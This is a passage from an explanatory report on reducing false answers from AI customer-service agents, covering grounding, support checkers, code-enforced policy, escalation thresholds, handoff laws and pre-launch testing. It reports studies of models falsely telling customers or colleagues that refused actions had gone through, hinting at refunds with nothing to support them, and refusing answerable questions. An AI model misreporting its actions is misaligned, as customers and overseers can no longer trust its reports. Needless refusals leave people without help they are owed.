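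This is close to a best case, because the researchers had collected one web page per question and 982 of the pages contained the answer. The other 18 did not, which gave each product 54 chances to decline. CustomGPT.ai's product answered anyway 9 times, OpenAI's 12 times and Google's 53 times. Of Google's 53 answers, 33 were correct, presumably because the model had learned the facts in training. It is unlikely to have learned a small shop's returns policy, so more of its unsupported answers to the shop's customers would be false. Declining also has a drawback, because it leaves the customer without an answer. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 11.1% of all questions and Google's only 0.2%.

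Models also add unsupported claims when they have the right document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) quotes results from the company Vectara, which measures how often models do this when summarising a document. In October 2026, the newest models from four leading developers had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, so a firm can't count on the next model to solve the problem.

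### When the retrieved text is insufficient

The passages that best match a question don't always answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study done largely at Google, defines retrieved text as sufficient if it allows a plausible and definite answer to the question. The answer need not be true, because a system that has to check sufficiency before it replies can't yet verify the answer.

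The models declined fewer questions when they were given retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without it and only 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Many of the extra answers were right, even some that went beyond the text, but when the text was insufficient, the models often answered wrongly instead of declining. Joren and colleagues then used a second model's rating of whether the text was sufficient, together with the first model's own confidence, to decide when the first model should answer. Among the questions it answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%.

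Those models are now old, but at least small models still have the problem. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" to questions that the documents didn't answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of those questions, and they refused up to 29.7% of the questions they could have answered.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, got a much better result from a similar instruction. He asked three-part questions and supplied text that covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the uncovered parts. After he added one sentence telling it to answer only from the material and admit any gap, it made none. A small Llama model went from 90% to 6%. The pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person, but the difference from Chen's result is probably due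 more to the texts. Mohammadi's were short and did not mention the missing part, whereas many of Chen's passages named the right people and events and lacked only the fact needed to answer. A shop's help pages are more like Chen's passages, since every page about returns looks relevant to a question about returns.

Searching for exact words instead of similar text can reduce fabrication. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three collections and let a model search repeatedly. The model gave an unsupported wrong answer 12.8% of the time when it searched by similarity and 8.3% of the time when it searched for exact words. An exact-word search can come back empty, which is a clearer sign that the firm never wrote the rule down.

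None of this catches the most likely error with the coffee machine, where the search finds the 30-day rule but misses the exception. The retrieved text is sufficient by Joren's definition because it allows a plausible and definite answer, so the model promises cash. A sufficiency check can't detect an exception that wasn't retrieved. The firm can fix this inexpensively by keeping each rule together with its exceptions when it splits its help pages into passages.

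### Citations

The firm can also require the AI to cite a source for every statement. The reply about the coffee machine might then read "You have 30 days to return it" and "You'll get your money back", each with a link to the returns page. Software can easily check that the linked passage exists and that the search fetched it.

A citation doesn't establish that the cited passage supports the statement. In the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, 98% of the wrong answers that CustomGPT.ai's product gave to questions answerable from the documents cited sources. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer. Citations are still useful because they make checking faster, both for the customer and for any software that processes the answer next.

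Some checks don't need a language model. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for each stated value in the source text, first exactly, then approximately, then next to an expected label such as "Total:". An invented 14-day limit would fail if the page contains only "30 days". The researchers work for the company that sells the system, and their worked example uses made-up figures. The method can't check a claim such as "You'll get your money back", which contains no value to look up.

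### A second model as a check

For statements like that, many firms use a support checker, a second model that judges whether the retrieved text supports the draft. The checker should reject the promise of cash if the retrieved text includes the exception and the checker is also given the customer's message. But if the search missed the exception, the checker will approve the promise because, like the first model, it doesn't have that text.

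Hobbs and Hinson tested checkers on 29,320 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. Two commercial checkers, each used alone, accepted about 89% of the supported claims and flagged about 67% of the unsupported ones. The researchers' own system, which combines several models, did slightly better overall, averaging 79.5% across the two kinds of claim. Its score ranged from 60% to 91% depending on the collection of text, and the collections did not include a shop's returns policy.

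A checker with these figures blocks far more true answers than fabrications, because most of what an AI agent tells customers is true. If 1% of 10,000 answers contain a fabrication, the checker stops 67 of the 100 fabrications but also blocks about 1,089 true answers. The fabrication rate among the answers that go out drops from 1% to about 0.4%, but 94% of the 1,156 blocked answers were true. If the firm passes all the blocked answers to representatives at $6 each, stopping one fabrication costs about $104. If the representatives are wrong 5% of the time, they also misinform about 58 customers, nearly as many as the checker protected. The firm would do better to run the checker only where a false answer is expensive, or to have the AI agent search again and redraft before a representative gets involved.

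The customer service data are thinner. Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, compared five versions of a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on complaints, all built on a small Llama model. Each version held 30 conversations with a simulated customer:

| Version | Fabrications per reply | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0.82 | 18 of 30 |
| Stricter instructions | 0.77 | 19 of 30 |
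| Each claim checked separately | 0.59 | 15 of 30 |
| Draft corrected by an editing step | 0.45 | 17 of 30 |
| Work divided among four specialised roles | 0.42 | 14 of 30 |

The editing step removed almost half of the fabrications, but only one more conversation in 30 became free of them, so nearly as many customers still received false information. These counts are rough because they come from an automatic detector, and human reviewers found that only about 55% of what it flagged was false.

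Two standard checkers did worse on the same chatbot, with about 30% of their flags correct. They flagged questions to the customer and polite phrases such as "Feel free to ask" because legal documents don't contain them. *MAM-AI* (2026), which tested a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reported a more serious problem, in which a purpose-built checker marked refusals as failures. A shop using such a checker would block the safest reply its AI agent can give, "I can't find our rule on that".

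The firm also has to decide what to do with a rejected sentence. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that deleting unsupported claims left fewer behind than having a model rewrite them. But in the coffee machine example, deleting "You'll get your money back" leaves "You have 30 days to return it", which is true but misleading. For refunds, it is safer to withhold the whole reply.

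Neither model is good at noticing small exaggerations. In Mohammadi's pilot, most of what remained after the extra instruction was text that the models had strengthened, such as changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". One judge model found such changes in 2% of Claude's answers to covered parts, and a stronger judge found them in 17%. A shop whose policy says refunds "usually" arrive within five days should expect its AI agent to sometimes drop the "usually".

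### Rules written as code

Everything described so far leaves the decision to a language model. A short program could instead take the purchase date and the condition of the box and return "store credit, $400". *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls relying on written instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement. Instructions can guide a model but can't guarantee what it does, so the paper recommends hard rules wherever the policy is definite enough.

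The evidence for this is strong for actions. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a model to turn a written policy into code that blocks forbidden actions, and tested it on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench, a simulated customer service test. With a mid-sized open model as the AI agent, the code reduced the share of booking changes that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks. In the shop tasks, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The agent made 116 changes to bookings instead of 353, but completed its tasks at least as reliably as before, and each check takes microseconds.

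Getting the code right is harder. In the same project, more than a third of the airline rules the model first extracted could not work as written. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every function, including the two that look up who the user is, so no conversation could have begun. Another rule required the customer's approval before the AI agent could check a flight's status. Simple automatic tests caught defects of this kind. To find rules that were too strict, the researchers replayed old conversations and looked for legitimate actions that the code would have refused. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports a similar gain for code that handles dates and arithmetic, where one round of repairs against old records cut the share of correct actions wrongly flagged from 11.3% to 1.4%.

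Returns rules are well suited to software checks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares a simulated shop, whose software has 32 built-in policy checks, with an airline whose software doesn't check whether a customer may cancel. The shop's written policy had two ambiguities, but the software prevented both from causing harm. The airline's rules depend on one another in complicated ways, and only the AI agent could keep an ambiguity from leading to a wrong cancellation.

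Even so, some of the facts the program needs exist only in the conversation. *PolicyGuide* (2026) sorted the shop's 28 policy requirements by what it takes to check them. Thirteen depended on the dialogue, 14 on looking something up first, and one on both, so none could be checked from the details of the requested action alone. The order system records when the customer bought the coffee machine but not whether she opened it. If she writes "I've made two cups with it and I hate it", the model has to infer that the box is open and enter this correctly. If it gets this wrong, the code will approve a cash refund without an error message.

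Code that blocks an action also doesn't control what the AI agent tells the customer about it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reproduces a simulated chat about resistance bands in which the system had twice replied that the order was not eligible for return. GPT-5.5 correctly told the customer that no refund had gone through, but added that one "should" follow once somebody reclassified the item. Nothing in the records supported that. The customer didn't get a refund she wasn't owed, but she was left with false hope and a reason to write again.

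### Fixed wording

The firm can also control the wording by writing it in advance. For the coffee machine, the program would pick an approved sentence, such as "Because the box has been opened, we can offer you store credit of $___", and fill in the amount from the order record. The model still reads the customer's message and may write the greeting, but it can't change the sentence about the $400.

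Tying answers to company records is worthwhile mainly for statements that would seriously harm a customer if they were false, such as those about refund eligibility, allergens or the limits of an insurance policy. These are few enough that a lawyer can read them all. The German clinic Aesthetify needed only one approved sentence about its doctors' qualifications.

A system limited to fixed wording risks choosing the wrong answer rather than inventing one. *RAL2M* (2026) studied service systems that may only give approved answers, and tested how well five language models could judge whether a stored answer fitted a customer's question. Working alone, the models were right between 43% and 64% of the time. They were small models, but the result is a good reason to let code choose the answer where it can. An approved answer can also be false, in which case everyone who asks that question receives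 it. The false reply Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt was probably a stored one.

### Confirming an action before reporting it

Suppose the customer accepts the credit and the AI agent writes "I've added $400 to your account". This is true only if the payment system has added the $400.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models on office tasks in simulated copies of products such as Salesforce and the support system Zendesk. In most tasks the software refused every change and replied that "nothing was changed". Of 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 290, or about 13%, contained a false claim about an action or a record, and every model made at least one. Typically the model told a customer or colleague that the refused change had gone through. In one task the AI agent had to add a note to a patient's ticket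 and tell the clinic that the record was up to date, and some models told the clinic this without having added the note.

The tasks were designed to tempt the models, so 13% is not an estimate for a real shop. But the error message was very clear, which suggests that a firm shouldn't rely on the model to report whether an action succeeded. The software can hold back any sentence that announces a completed action until the payment system has returned a success code, an amount and a reference number, and then fill in the sentence from those. If the system returns an error, the customer gets a different sentence. If it returns nothing, the software should look up the status before trying again, because a second attempt may pay the customer twice, for a total of $800.

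Tying answers to company records probably gives the most benefit for the effort of any method here. It requires no judgement about what a text means, and the firm already has the records.

### Errors that grounding leaves in place

An answer grounded in a company's records will be wrong if the records are wrong. *PolicyBank* (2026) found a sentence in τ-bench's airline policy that offers $50 per passenger to customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel. The intended rule was to compensate delayed passengers who qualify, whether or not they change or cancel. An AI agent that follows the text exactly will turn away people who are owed money, and any checker that tests whether the policy supports the reply will approve it. Setiawan (2026) tested the general case in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* by replacing the correct answer in a passage with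 a plausible wrong one. Telling small models to decline worked when the evidence was missing but not when it was wrong, probably because a page with a mistaken return period looks like any other page.

Missing and conflicting rules are just as common. *τ^τ-Bench*, a recent relative of τ-bench, simulates a retailer with a few rules known only to its operations manager and others on which its documents disagree. Grounding can at best get the AI agent to say that it found no rule, which would have helped at Cursor.

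When records disagree, models often rely on the wrong one. In another of Sadon's tasks, Zendesk listed a ticket as solved, while planted chat messages claimed that somebody had reopened it. Sixteen of the 19 models reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported it as open even though it noted that Zendesk still showed the ticket as solved. The firm has to decide in advance which record takes precedence, and delete the others or add dates to them.

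Finally, a model can have the right text and misapply it. Joren and colleagues found that models gave wrong answers even when the text was sufficient to answer correctly, and the bank tasks in τ-Knowledge were still hard for models given exactly the right documents. Most of these errors aren't fabrications by the definition used earlier. So if a firm improves its grounding, its fabrication rate may fall much faster than the number of customers it misinforms.

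### Salesforce's turn to fixed rules

Salesforce, whose Agentforce product lets firms build AI agents, made the best-known move towards stricter methods. According to Open Magazine's *Salesforce’s AI Reality Check*, it had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 in 2025 because it expected AI to take over much of the work. In December the technology site The Information reported that executives had had "more trust in the LLM a year ago" (large language model). *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* recounts this report but disputes that Salesforce was retreating.

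Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) largely agrees with the report. It concedes that "LLMs alone cannot close that last mile" between a demonstration and daily use. It says language models should work out what the customer wants, and critical actions should then run through deterministic logic, meaning ordinary code that gives the same result every time. Salesforce calls this "a step forward" for AI. A guide by Olfa Kharrat, a product director at the company, sets out six levels of control, from free reasoning through grounding to scripts, which roughly match the order of this section.

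Salesforce sells the scripts, so it has an interest in persuading firms that they need them. Neither its year-end statement nor its later essay on scripts gives error rates from before and after the change. Still, the company had promoted autonomous AI heavily, so it had little to gain from admitting that the models were not reliable enough.

Fixed rules make an AI agent less flexible. A shop with approved sentences for opened and unopened boxes has none for a customer whose machine arrived already opened, and she will need a representative. Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* describes such a problem with the company's own support agent, which at first recommended competitors' software to customers. Salesforce told it never to mention another company's product. The agent then couldn't help customers connect Salesforce to tools they already owned, a common reason to contact support.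 The company replaced the rule by telling the agent to act in the customer's best interest while keeping its identity as a Salesforce employee. Salesforce says this works better, but no program can check whether the agent is following the instruction.

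## Passing the customer to a person

The shop has no approved wording for a customer whose coffee machine arrives in an already opened box, so the AI agent should pass her to a representative. Escalation is easy to justify when the agent has no answer, but the decision is harder when it has a plausible answer that may be false.

### Answering only the safer questions

In selective answering, software estimates the chance that a draft answer is false. If the estimate is below a set limit, the customer gets the answer, and otherwise the software escalates. A stricter limit lowers both the AI agent's error rate and its coverage. The figures below are for an imaginary shop with 10,000 refund questions, whose representatives are wrong 5% of the time:

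| Highest estimated chance of error allowed | Coverage | Share of AI answers that are false | False answers from the AI agent | False answers from representatives | All false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 4.0% | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.5% | 225 | 50 | 275 |
| 5% | 75% | 1.2% | 90 | 125 | 215 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.4% | 20 | 250 | 270 |
| AI agent switched off | 0% | – | 0 | 500 | 500 |

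Tightening the limit from 5% to 2% cuts the AI agent's error rate by two-thirds, but 55 more customers receive a false answer. The change moves 2,500 questions to representatives, who get 125 of them wrong, while the AI agent would have got 70 wrong. If a representative's answer costs $5.50 more, the shop also pays an extra $13,750. The shop misinforms the fewest customers when the AI agent keeps every question that it is less likely than a representative to get wrong. The break-even formula then adjusts that limit for costs.

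The table makes escalation look slightly better than it is, because it applies a 5% error rate for representatives to every kind of question. Questions that are hard for the software are often hard for people too.

### How far to trust a model's confidence

A firm can get the estimate by asking the model how sure it is, using the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or having it answer several times and checking whether the answers agree. Checking for agreement works well when the model makes up a different rule each time, but much less well for an invention like Cursor's device limit, which several customers received in the same form.

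Models are usually overconfident. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on about 2,500 expert-level questions and required a confidence figure with each answer. The first models tested got fewer than one in seven right, and their confidence typically exceeded their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. This gap exaggerates the problem because the researchers had discarded questions that models could already answer. *Large Language Models are Overconfident and Amplify Human Bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%.

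Training can narrow the gap, though the small model that He and colleagues trained still fell short of its 90% target.

### Setting the limit with a guarantee

The firm can use the confidence figure to rank answers from safer to riskier without taking it literally, then use graded examples to choose a cutoff. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for doing this when, for example, the shop wants to be 95% sure that no more than 2% of the answers its AI agent sends are false.

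1. It lists the limits it would consider, here 2%, 5% and 10%, before looking at any results.
2. It takes a random sample of 2,000 real questions, has the AI agent draft an answer to each, and has people grade the drafts.
3. Starting with the strictest limit, it counts the false answers among those the AI agent would have sent. It then calculates how likely so few would be if the true rate were 2%. If the chance is below 5%, the limit passes and the shop tries the next one.
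4. It stops at the first failure and uses the last limit that passed.

If the sample matches the table, the 2% limit lets through 1,000 answers, four of them false, and passes easily. The 5% limit lets through 1,500, with 18 false. It also passes, because a true rate of 2% would produce 18 or fewer false answers only about 1% of the time. The 10% limit lets through 1,800, with 45 false, a rate of 2.5%, and fails. The shop therefore uses the 5% limit. The shop tests the limits in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, so even with several tests, the overall risk of choosing a limit that lets through too many false answers stays at or below 5%.

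*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) is simpler and suits a target stated as a share of all questions, including the escalated ones. The shop picks the loosest limit for which

(*F* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ target,

where *n* is the number of graded questions and *F* is the number of false answers the AI agent would have sent. With a target of 1%, the 5% limit passes at 19/2,001, or 0.95%, and the 10% limit fails at 46/2,001, or 2.3%. The formula works because loosening the limit can only add false answers. The share of *sent* answers that are false can move in either direction, so a target of that kind needs the longer method. The simpler method also promises less. It keeps the rate below 1% on average over many possible samples, and the shop can't be 95% sure that its own sample was a typical one.

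Neither method requires the model's confidence to be accurate. If the score is worthless, no useful limit passes, and the shop sends nearly everything to representatives. Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of calibration to language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* and kept false answers to general-knowledge questions within their chosen bound.

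The main assumption, that new questions and answers resemble the graded sample, is harder to meet in customer service. If the shop changes its returns policy on Monday, or its supplier updates the model, the guarantee no longer covers what customers are told. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each subject separately. The overall rate can be 2% while the rate on damaged goods is 20%, if few people ask about them. The shop can calibrate each severity class separately, but the most serious class usually has the fewest questions to grade. The guarantee also depends on accurate grading. If the graders work from an outdated returns page, they will mark outdated answers as correct.

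### Four reasons to escalate

An AI system can pass the customer to a person when its confidence is low, when errors on the subject are expensive, when the customer asks for a person, or when there are signs of distress or dispute.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Questions for which the firm has no clear rule | False answers that get a high confidence score |
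| High-loss subject | Confident errors about allergens, cover or large refunds | Errors on subjects the firm thought harmless |
| Customer's request | Conversations that the customer can see are failing | False answers that she believes |
| Distress or dispute | Refusals that she challenges, and urgent problems | Refusals that she accepts politely |

The subject of the question is the only trigger for a handoff that works even when the model assigns high confidence to a false answer and the customer believes it. It also wastes the most staff time, because representatives get easy questions about allergens along with the hard ones. This is probably worthwhile for a shop with a few dangerous subjects.

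A request for a person is the easiest trigger to recognise, and plenty of customers would use it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes an Ipsos survey in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and 85% said they usually needed one to solve their problem. But customers who believe a fabricated answer, as some of Cursor's customers believed the device rule, have no reason to ask for a person.

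Disputes deserve their own trigger for passing the customer to a person because chatbots have handled them badly. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which customers who used a chatbot resolved 58% of returns and cancellations, but only 17% of billing disputes. AI agents have become more capable since then, but disputes remain difficult because the customer is telling the firm that its records are wrong, and an AI agent grounded in those records will tend to repeat them.

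A sensible arrangement is to send questions on high-loss subjects to representatives regardless of the confidence score, apply a calibrated confidence threshold to the rest, and transfer any customer who asks for a person. Until recently, firms could decide whether to offer transfers on request.

### California's 15 minutes

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), the law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. During business hours, their chat and telephone systems must let Californian customers ask for a person through a commonly understood command or menu choice. The business must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer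 within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day.

Once a customer has reached a representative, the firm must try not to keep her waiting more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. The 15-minute rule doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law exempts free services, hospitals, credit reporting agencies and some regulated utility services. A firm doesn't violate the law if an emergency, an IT outage or something else beyond its control prevents it from complying.

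Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under the law. The law doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so a firm's total penalty is hard to predict. If every customer who waits too long counts separately, a thousand of them could cost a firm nearly $10 million. But a firm satisfies the good-faith test by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, and that wording leaves it plenty of room to argue that it did.

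Rick Chavez Zbur, the bill's author, argued that automated systems often fail to understand complex or sensitive problems, and that people who need housing services, health care or travel can face serious consequences when they can't reach a person. The sponsor, a district of the Communications Workers of America, added that the technology threatens its members' jobs. The complaint about customers may still be valid despite the union's obvious interest. The committee's analysis also mentions hallucination as a reason for concern, but the enacted text doesn't address whether the systems' answers are correct.

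In *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter on behalf of eleven trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that representatives working under time pressure would make more mistakes and could compromise customers' data. It gave the example of a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead account holder and wants to transfer a pension. Checking the caller's identity and authority takes time, and hurrying makes fraud more likely. The Chamber also expected firms to need hundreds of extra staff and to pass on the cost.

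The letter attacked a March draft that limited hold times to five minutes at a time and ten in total, and that seemed to require every online business to offer telephone support. The legislature raised the limits to 15 minutes and an hour, allowed appointments, and stated that firms need not open new channels. These changes answer much of the complaint about feasibility. The worry about rushed answers remains, though it is weaker, because a prosecutor can measure how long a customer waited but has no power under this law to object if a representative gave her a wrong answer within the time limit.

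The free-market Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) argued that chatbots exist partly to absorb sudden surges in demand, which the same draft's fixed time limit would force firms to meet with staff. It also pointed out that the bill didn't require firms to log response times, so prosecutors would depend on customers' complaints. The enacted version has no logging duty either, and it widens this gap by dropping the draft's complaint procedure. The foundation would have preferred a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved. That would be closer to what customers want, but it needs a careful definition, because a customer who accepts a false "no refunds" and goes away looks the same as one whose problem the firm has solved.

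### New York City and Spain

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that would apply to businesses of any size that serve the city. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. California had passed a similar law three weeks before the proposal, although the mayor's office called the proposal the first of its kind in the country. New York's draft would cover much smaller businesses than California's law does, including local pharmacies with phone menus.

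As Brinsa describes the draft, the city would presume that a firm with an automated system and no route to a person is breaking the rule, and the firm would have to show otherwise. The route should take a single step, such as pressing 0, and come with an estimated wait. If nobody is free, the firm may offer one of seven alternatives, including a message with a stated reply time. The draft has no equivalent of California's 15 minutes. Violators would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed, which would matter far more than $525 to a shop that had wrongly refused a few hundred refunds.

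The New York draft would make it a deceptive and unconscionable practice to repeatedly and unreasonably send customers to unhelpful menus or answer them with "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information". If "repeatedly and unreasonably" also applies to false answers, one invented refund rule wouldn't violate this provision, though it could still violate the general law on deception. The draft sets no numerical limit on false answers.

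It would, however, require firms to count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations ended in a resolution without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. Brinsa explains that managers often judge a chatbot by "containment", the share of conversations that never reach an employee, so a customer who gives up counts as a success. The count of repeat contacts is useful because it exposes some of those failures.

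Spain went further by setting numerical standards in its customer service law, Ley 10/2025 of December 2025, which gives firms twelve months to adapt. The law covers large companies, generally those with at least 250 employees or turnover above €50 million, and suppliers of basic services such as energy and telecommunications, whatever their size. These firms may not rely on automated answering alone and must let customers speak to a person on request. On average, they must answer 95% of calls within three minutes, and they must resolve most complaints within 15 working days.

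Spanish law sets a tolerable failure rate for customer service of one call in twenty, but only for slow answers, not false ones. A legislature can set such a limit for waiting because being slow is not otherwise unlawful, and because a telephone system records every wait without anyone having to judge it. A false statement about a refund is otherwise unlawful, and someone has to judge whether it is false. Of the three sets of rules, only New York's addresses accuracy, and a firm could meet every deadline in California and Spain while its AI agent and its representatives both misinformed customers.

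### Whether the representative corrects the error

All of this assumes that a person will correct the mistake. In Moffatt's case, an Air Canada employee recognised the mistake, but the airline still refused to pay.

Brinsa makes the general point that a representative who can't reverse a charge, or reach anyone who can, can't resolve the customer's problem. Firms therefore need a rule on what representatives may do when the AI agent has misinformed a customer. If a representative can refund up to $50 and the false promise was worth $400, the customer needs a third conversation. A firm could fix much of this problem by letting representatives honour a reasonable promise that appears in the chat log, up to the limit for the severity class.

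A representative may also repeat the AI agent's answer. Escalation often begins with a summary, and if software has wrongly written "customer was told she qualifies for cash", the representative starts with false information that looks like a company record. No published study seems to measure how often this happens in customer service, but there is related evidence from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy also fell, from 82% to 45.5%.

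*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The effect should be smaller in a shop than in radiology, because a representative can look up a returns policy more easily than a radiologist can settle a doubtful scan. But it won't vanish if she has only three minutes per customer.

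*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support staff at a software company. Staff resolved about 15% more problems per hour when they saw AI-suggested replies, which they could ignore, and the least experienced gained most. The study measured speed, resolution and customer satisfaction, but not whether each reply was true. Satisfaction can't stand in for accuracy, because a customer who is falsely promised money can be very satisfied until it fails to arrive.

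A representative who sees a fluent answer from the AI agent first is inclined to approve it. It would help to show the representative the customer's own words and the relevant policy before the AI agent's reply, and to mark anything the AI agent promised as unchecked. The CMA advises that experienced people should review AI conversations, but these reviewers are also inclined to approve a fluent answer if they see it first.

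Passing too many customers to representatives can overload them. Suppose a team can deal with 100 customers an hour. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a customer spends waiting and being served is 1/(capacity − arrivals) hours. That gives six minutes when 90 customers arrive each hour, 12 minutes when 95 do and a full hour when 99 do. Tightening the confidence limit slightly can therefore produce a very long queue when the team is already near capacity. Customers who abandon the queue are left with whatever the AI agent told them, or with nothing. The firm has to choose the limit and the number of representatives together, and keep spare capacity for failures such as a broken search index, which would lower the AI agent's confidence in every conversation at once.

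### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a firm that cut human support too far. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had taken on two-thirds of its customer service chats within a month, which it equated to the work of 700 full-time representatives. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna started recruiting remote workers with flexible hours so customers could always reach a person.

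Klarna began guaranteeing that customers could reach a person, but it kept using AI. By November 2025 it put the assistant's output at the equivalent of 853 representatives, more than before, so headlines that said the company was giving up on AI were wrong. It is also unclear whether false answers were the problem, because Klarna's public figures don't include an error rate. The company reported a 25% drop in repeat enquiries when it launched the assistant, which could mean that customers got better answers or that more of them gave up.

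Commonwealth Bank of Australia had a simpler capacity problem. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs.

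PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handover to a person into their AI services, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. A firm therefore doesn't pay for both the AI and a person to serve the same customer. But this pricing also gives the supplier a reason to let the AI guess instead of handing over. A firm that buys on these terms should decide for itself when the AI must pass a customer on.

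## Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

Grounding and escalation can lower an AI agent's error rate, but the firm still has to check whether the rate is below its limit. Before launch, it needs to test enough answers that a low measured rate is unlikely to be luck. After launch, it needs to monitor the rate for increases, because an edited help page or a model update can invalidate earlier test results.

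### How many answers to check

Suppose a shop allows fabrications in at most 0.2% of answers, and its staff find none in a random sample of 1,500. If the true rate were exactly 0.2% and the checks were independent, the chance of this result would be 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so the shop can be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.2%. By a shortcut called the rule of three, the rate is probably below 3/*n* after *n* clean checks. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean checks, or 1,000 hours of work at two minutes each, compared with 50 hours for 1,500 checks.

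The shop can still pass with a fabrication in its sample, but the sample has to be larger, about 2,400 answers if one is false and 3,900 if three are. It has to choose the size in advance. If it keeps adding answers after each failure until it passes, it gets several chances to pass by luck, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The smallest possible test is also hard for a good AI agent to pass. An agent with a true fabrication rate of 0.1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 1,500 answers without a fabrication. To give that agent roughly an 80% chance of passing, the shop would need to check about 9,700 answers and accept up to 12 fabrications.

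All these figures assume that the checks are independent. If the shop asks 30 questions 50 times each, it gets 1,500 answers but learns about only 30 questions.

A random sample also gives little information about rare subjects. If one question in 100 concerns allergens, a sample of 1,500 contains about 15 of them, and 15 answers without a fabrication show only that the rate for allergens is below about 18%. The shop needs a separate sample for each subject where an error would cause a large loss, and it must weight the results by how often customers ask about each subject when it calculates an overall rate. Suppose it finds three fabrications in 1,500 answers to ordinary questions and 15 in 1,500 answers to high-loss ones. Pooling the two samples gives 0.6%, but if only 10% of customers' questions are high-loss, the true overall rate is closer to 0.28% (0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1%).

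If the shop gets only 50 allergen questions a week, it would need 30 weeks to collect 1,500 real ones, so it will have to write most of its test questions itself. After launch, somebody can check all 50 answers every week.

### Test questions and real customers

Testing with simulated customers is cheap but tends to overstate how well the AI agent performs. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 shop and airline tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The same AI agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

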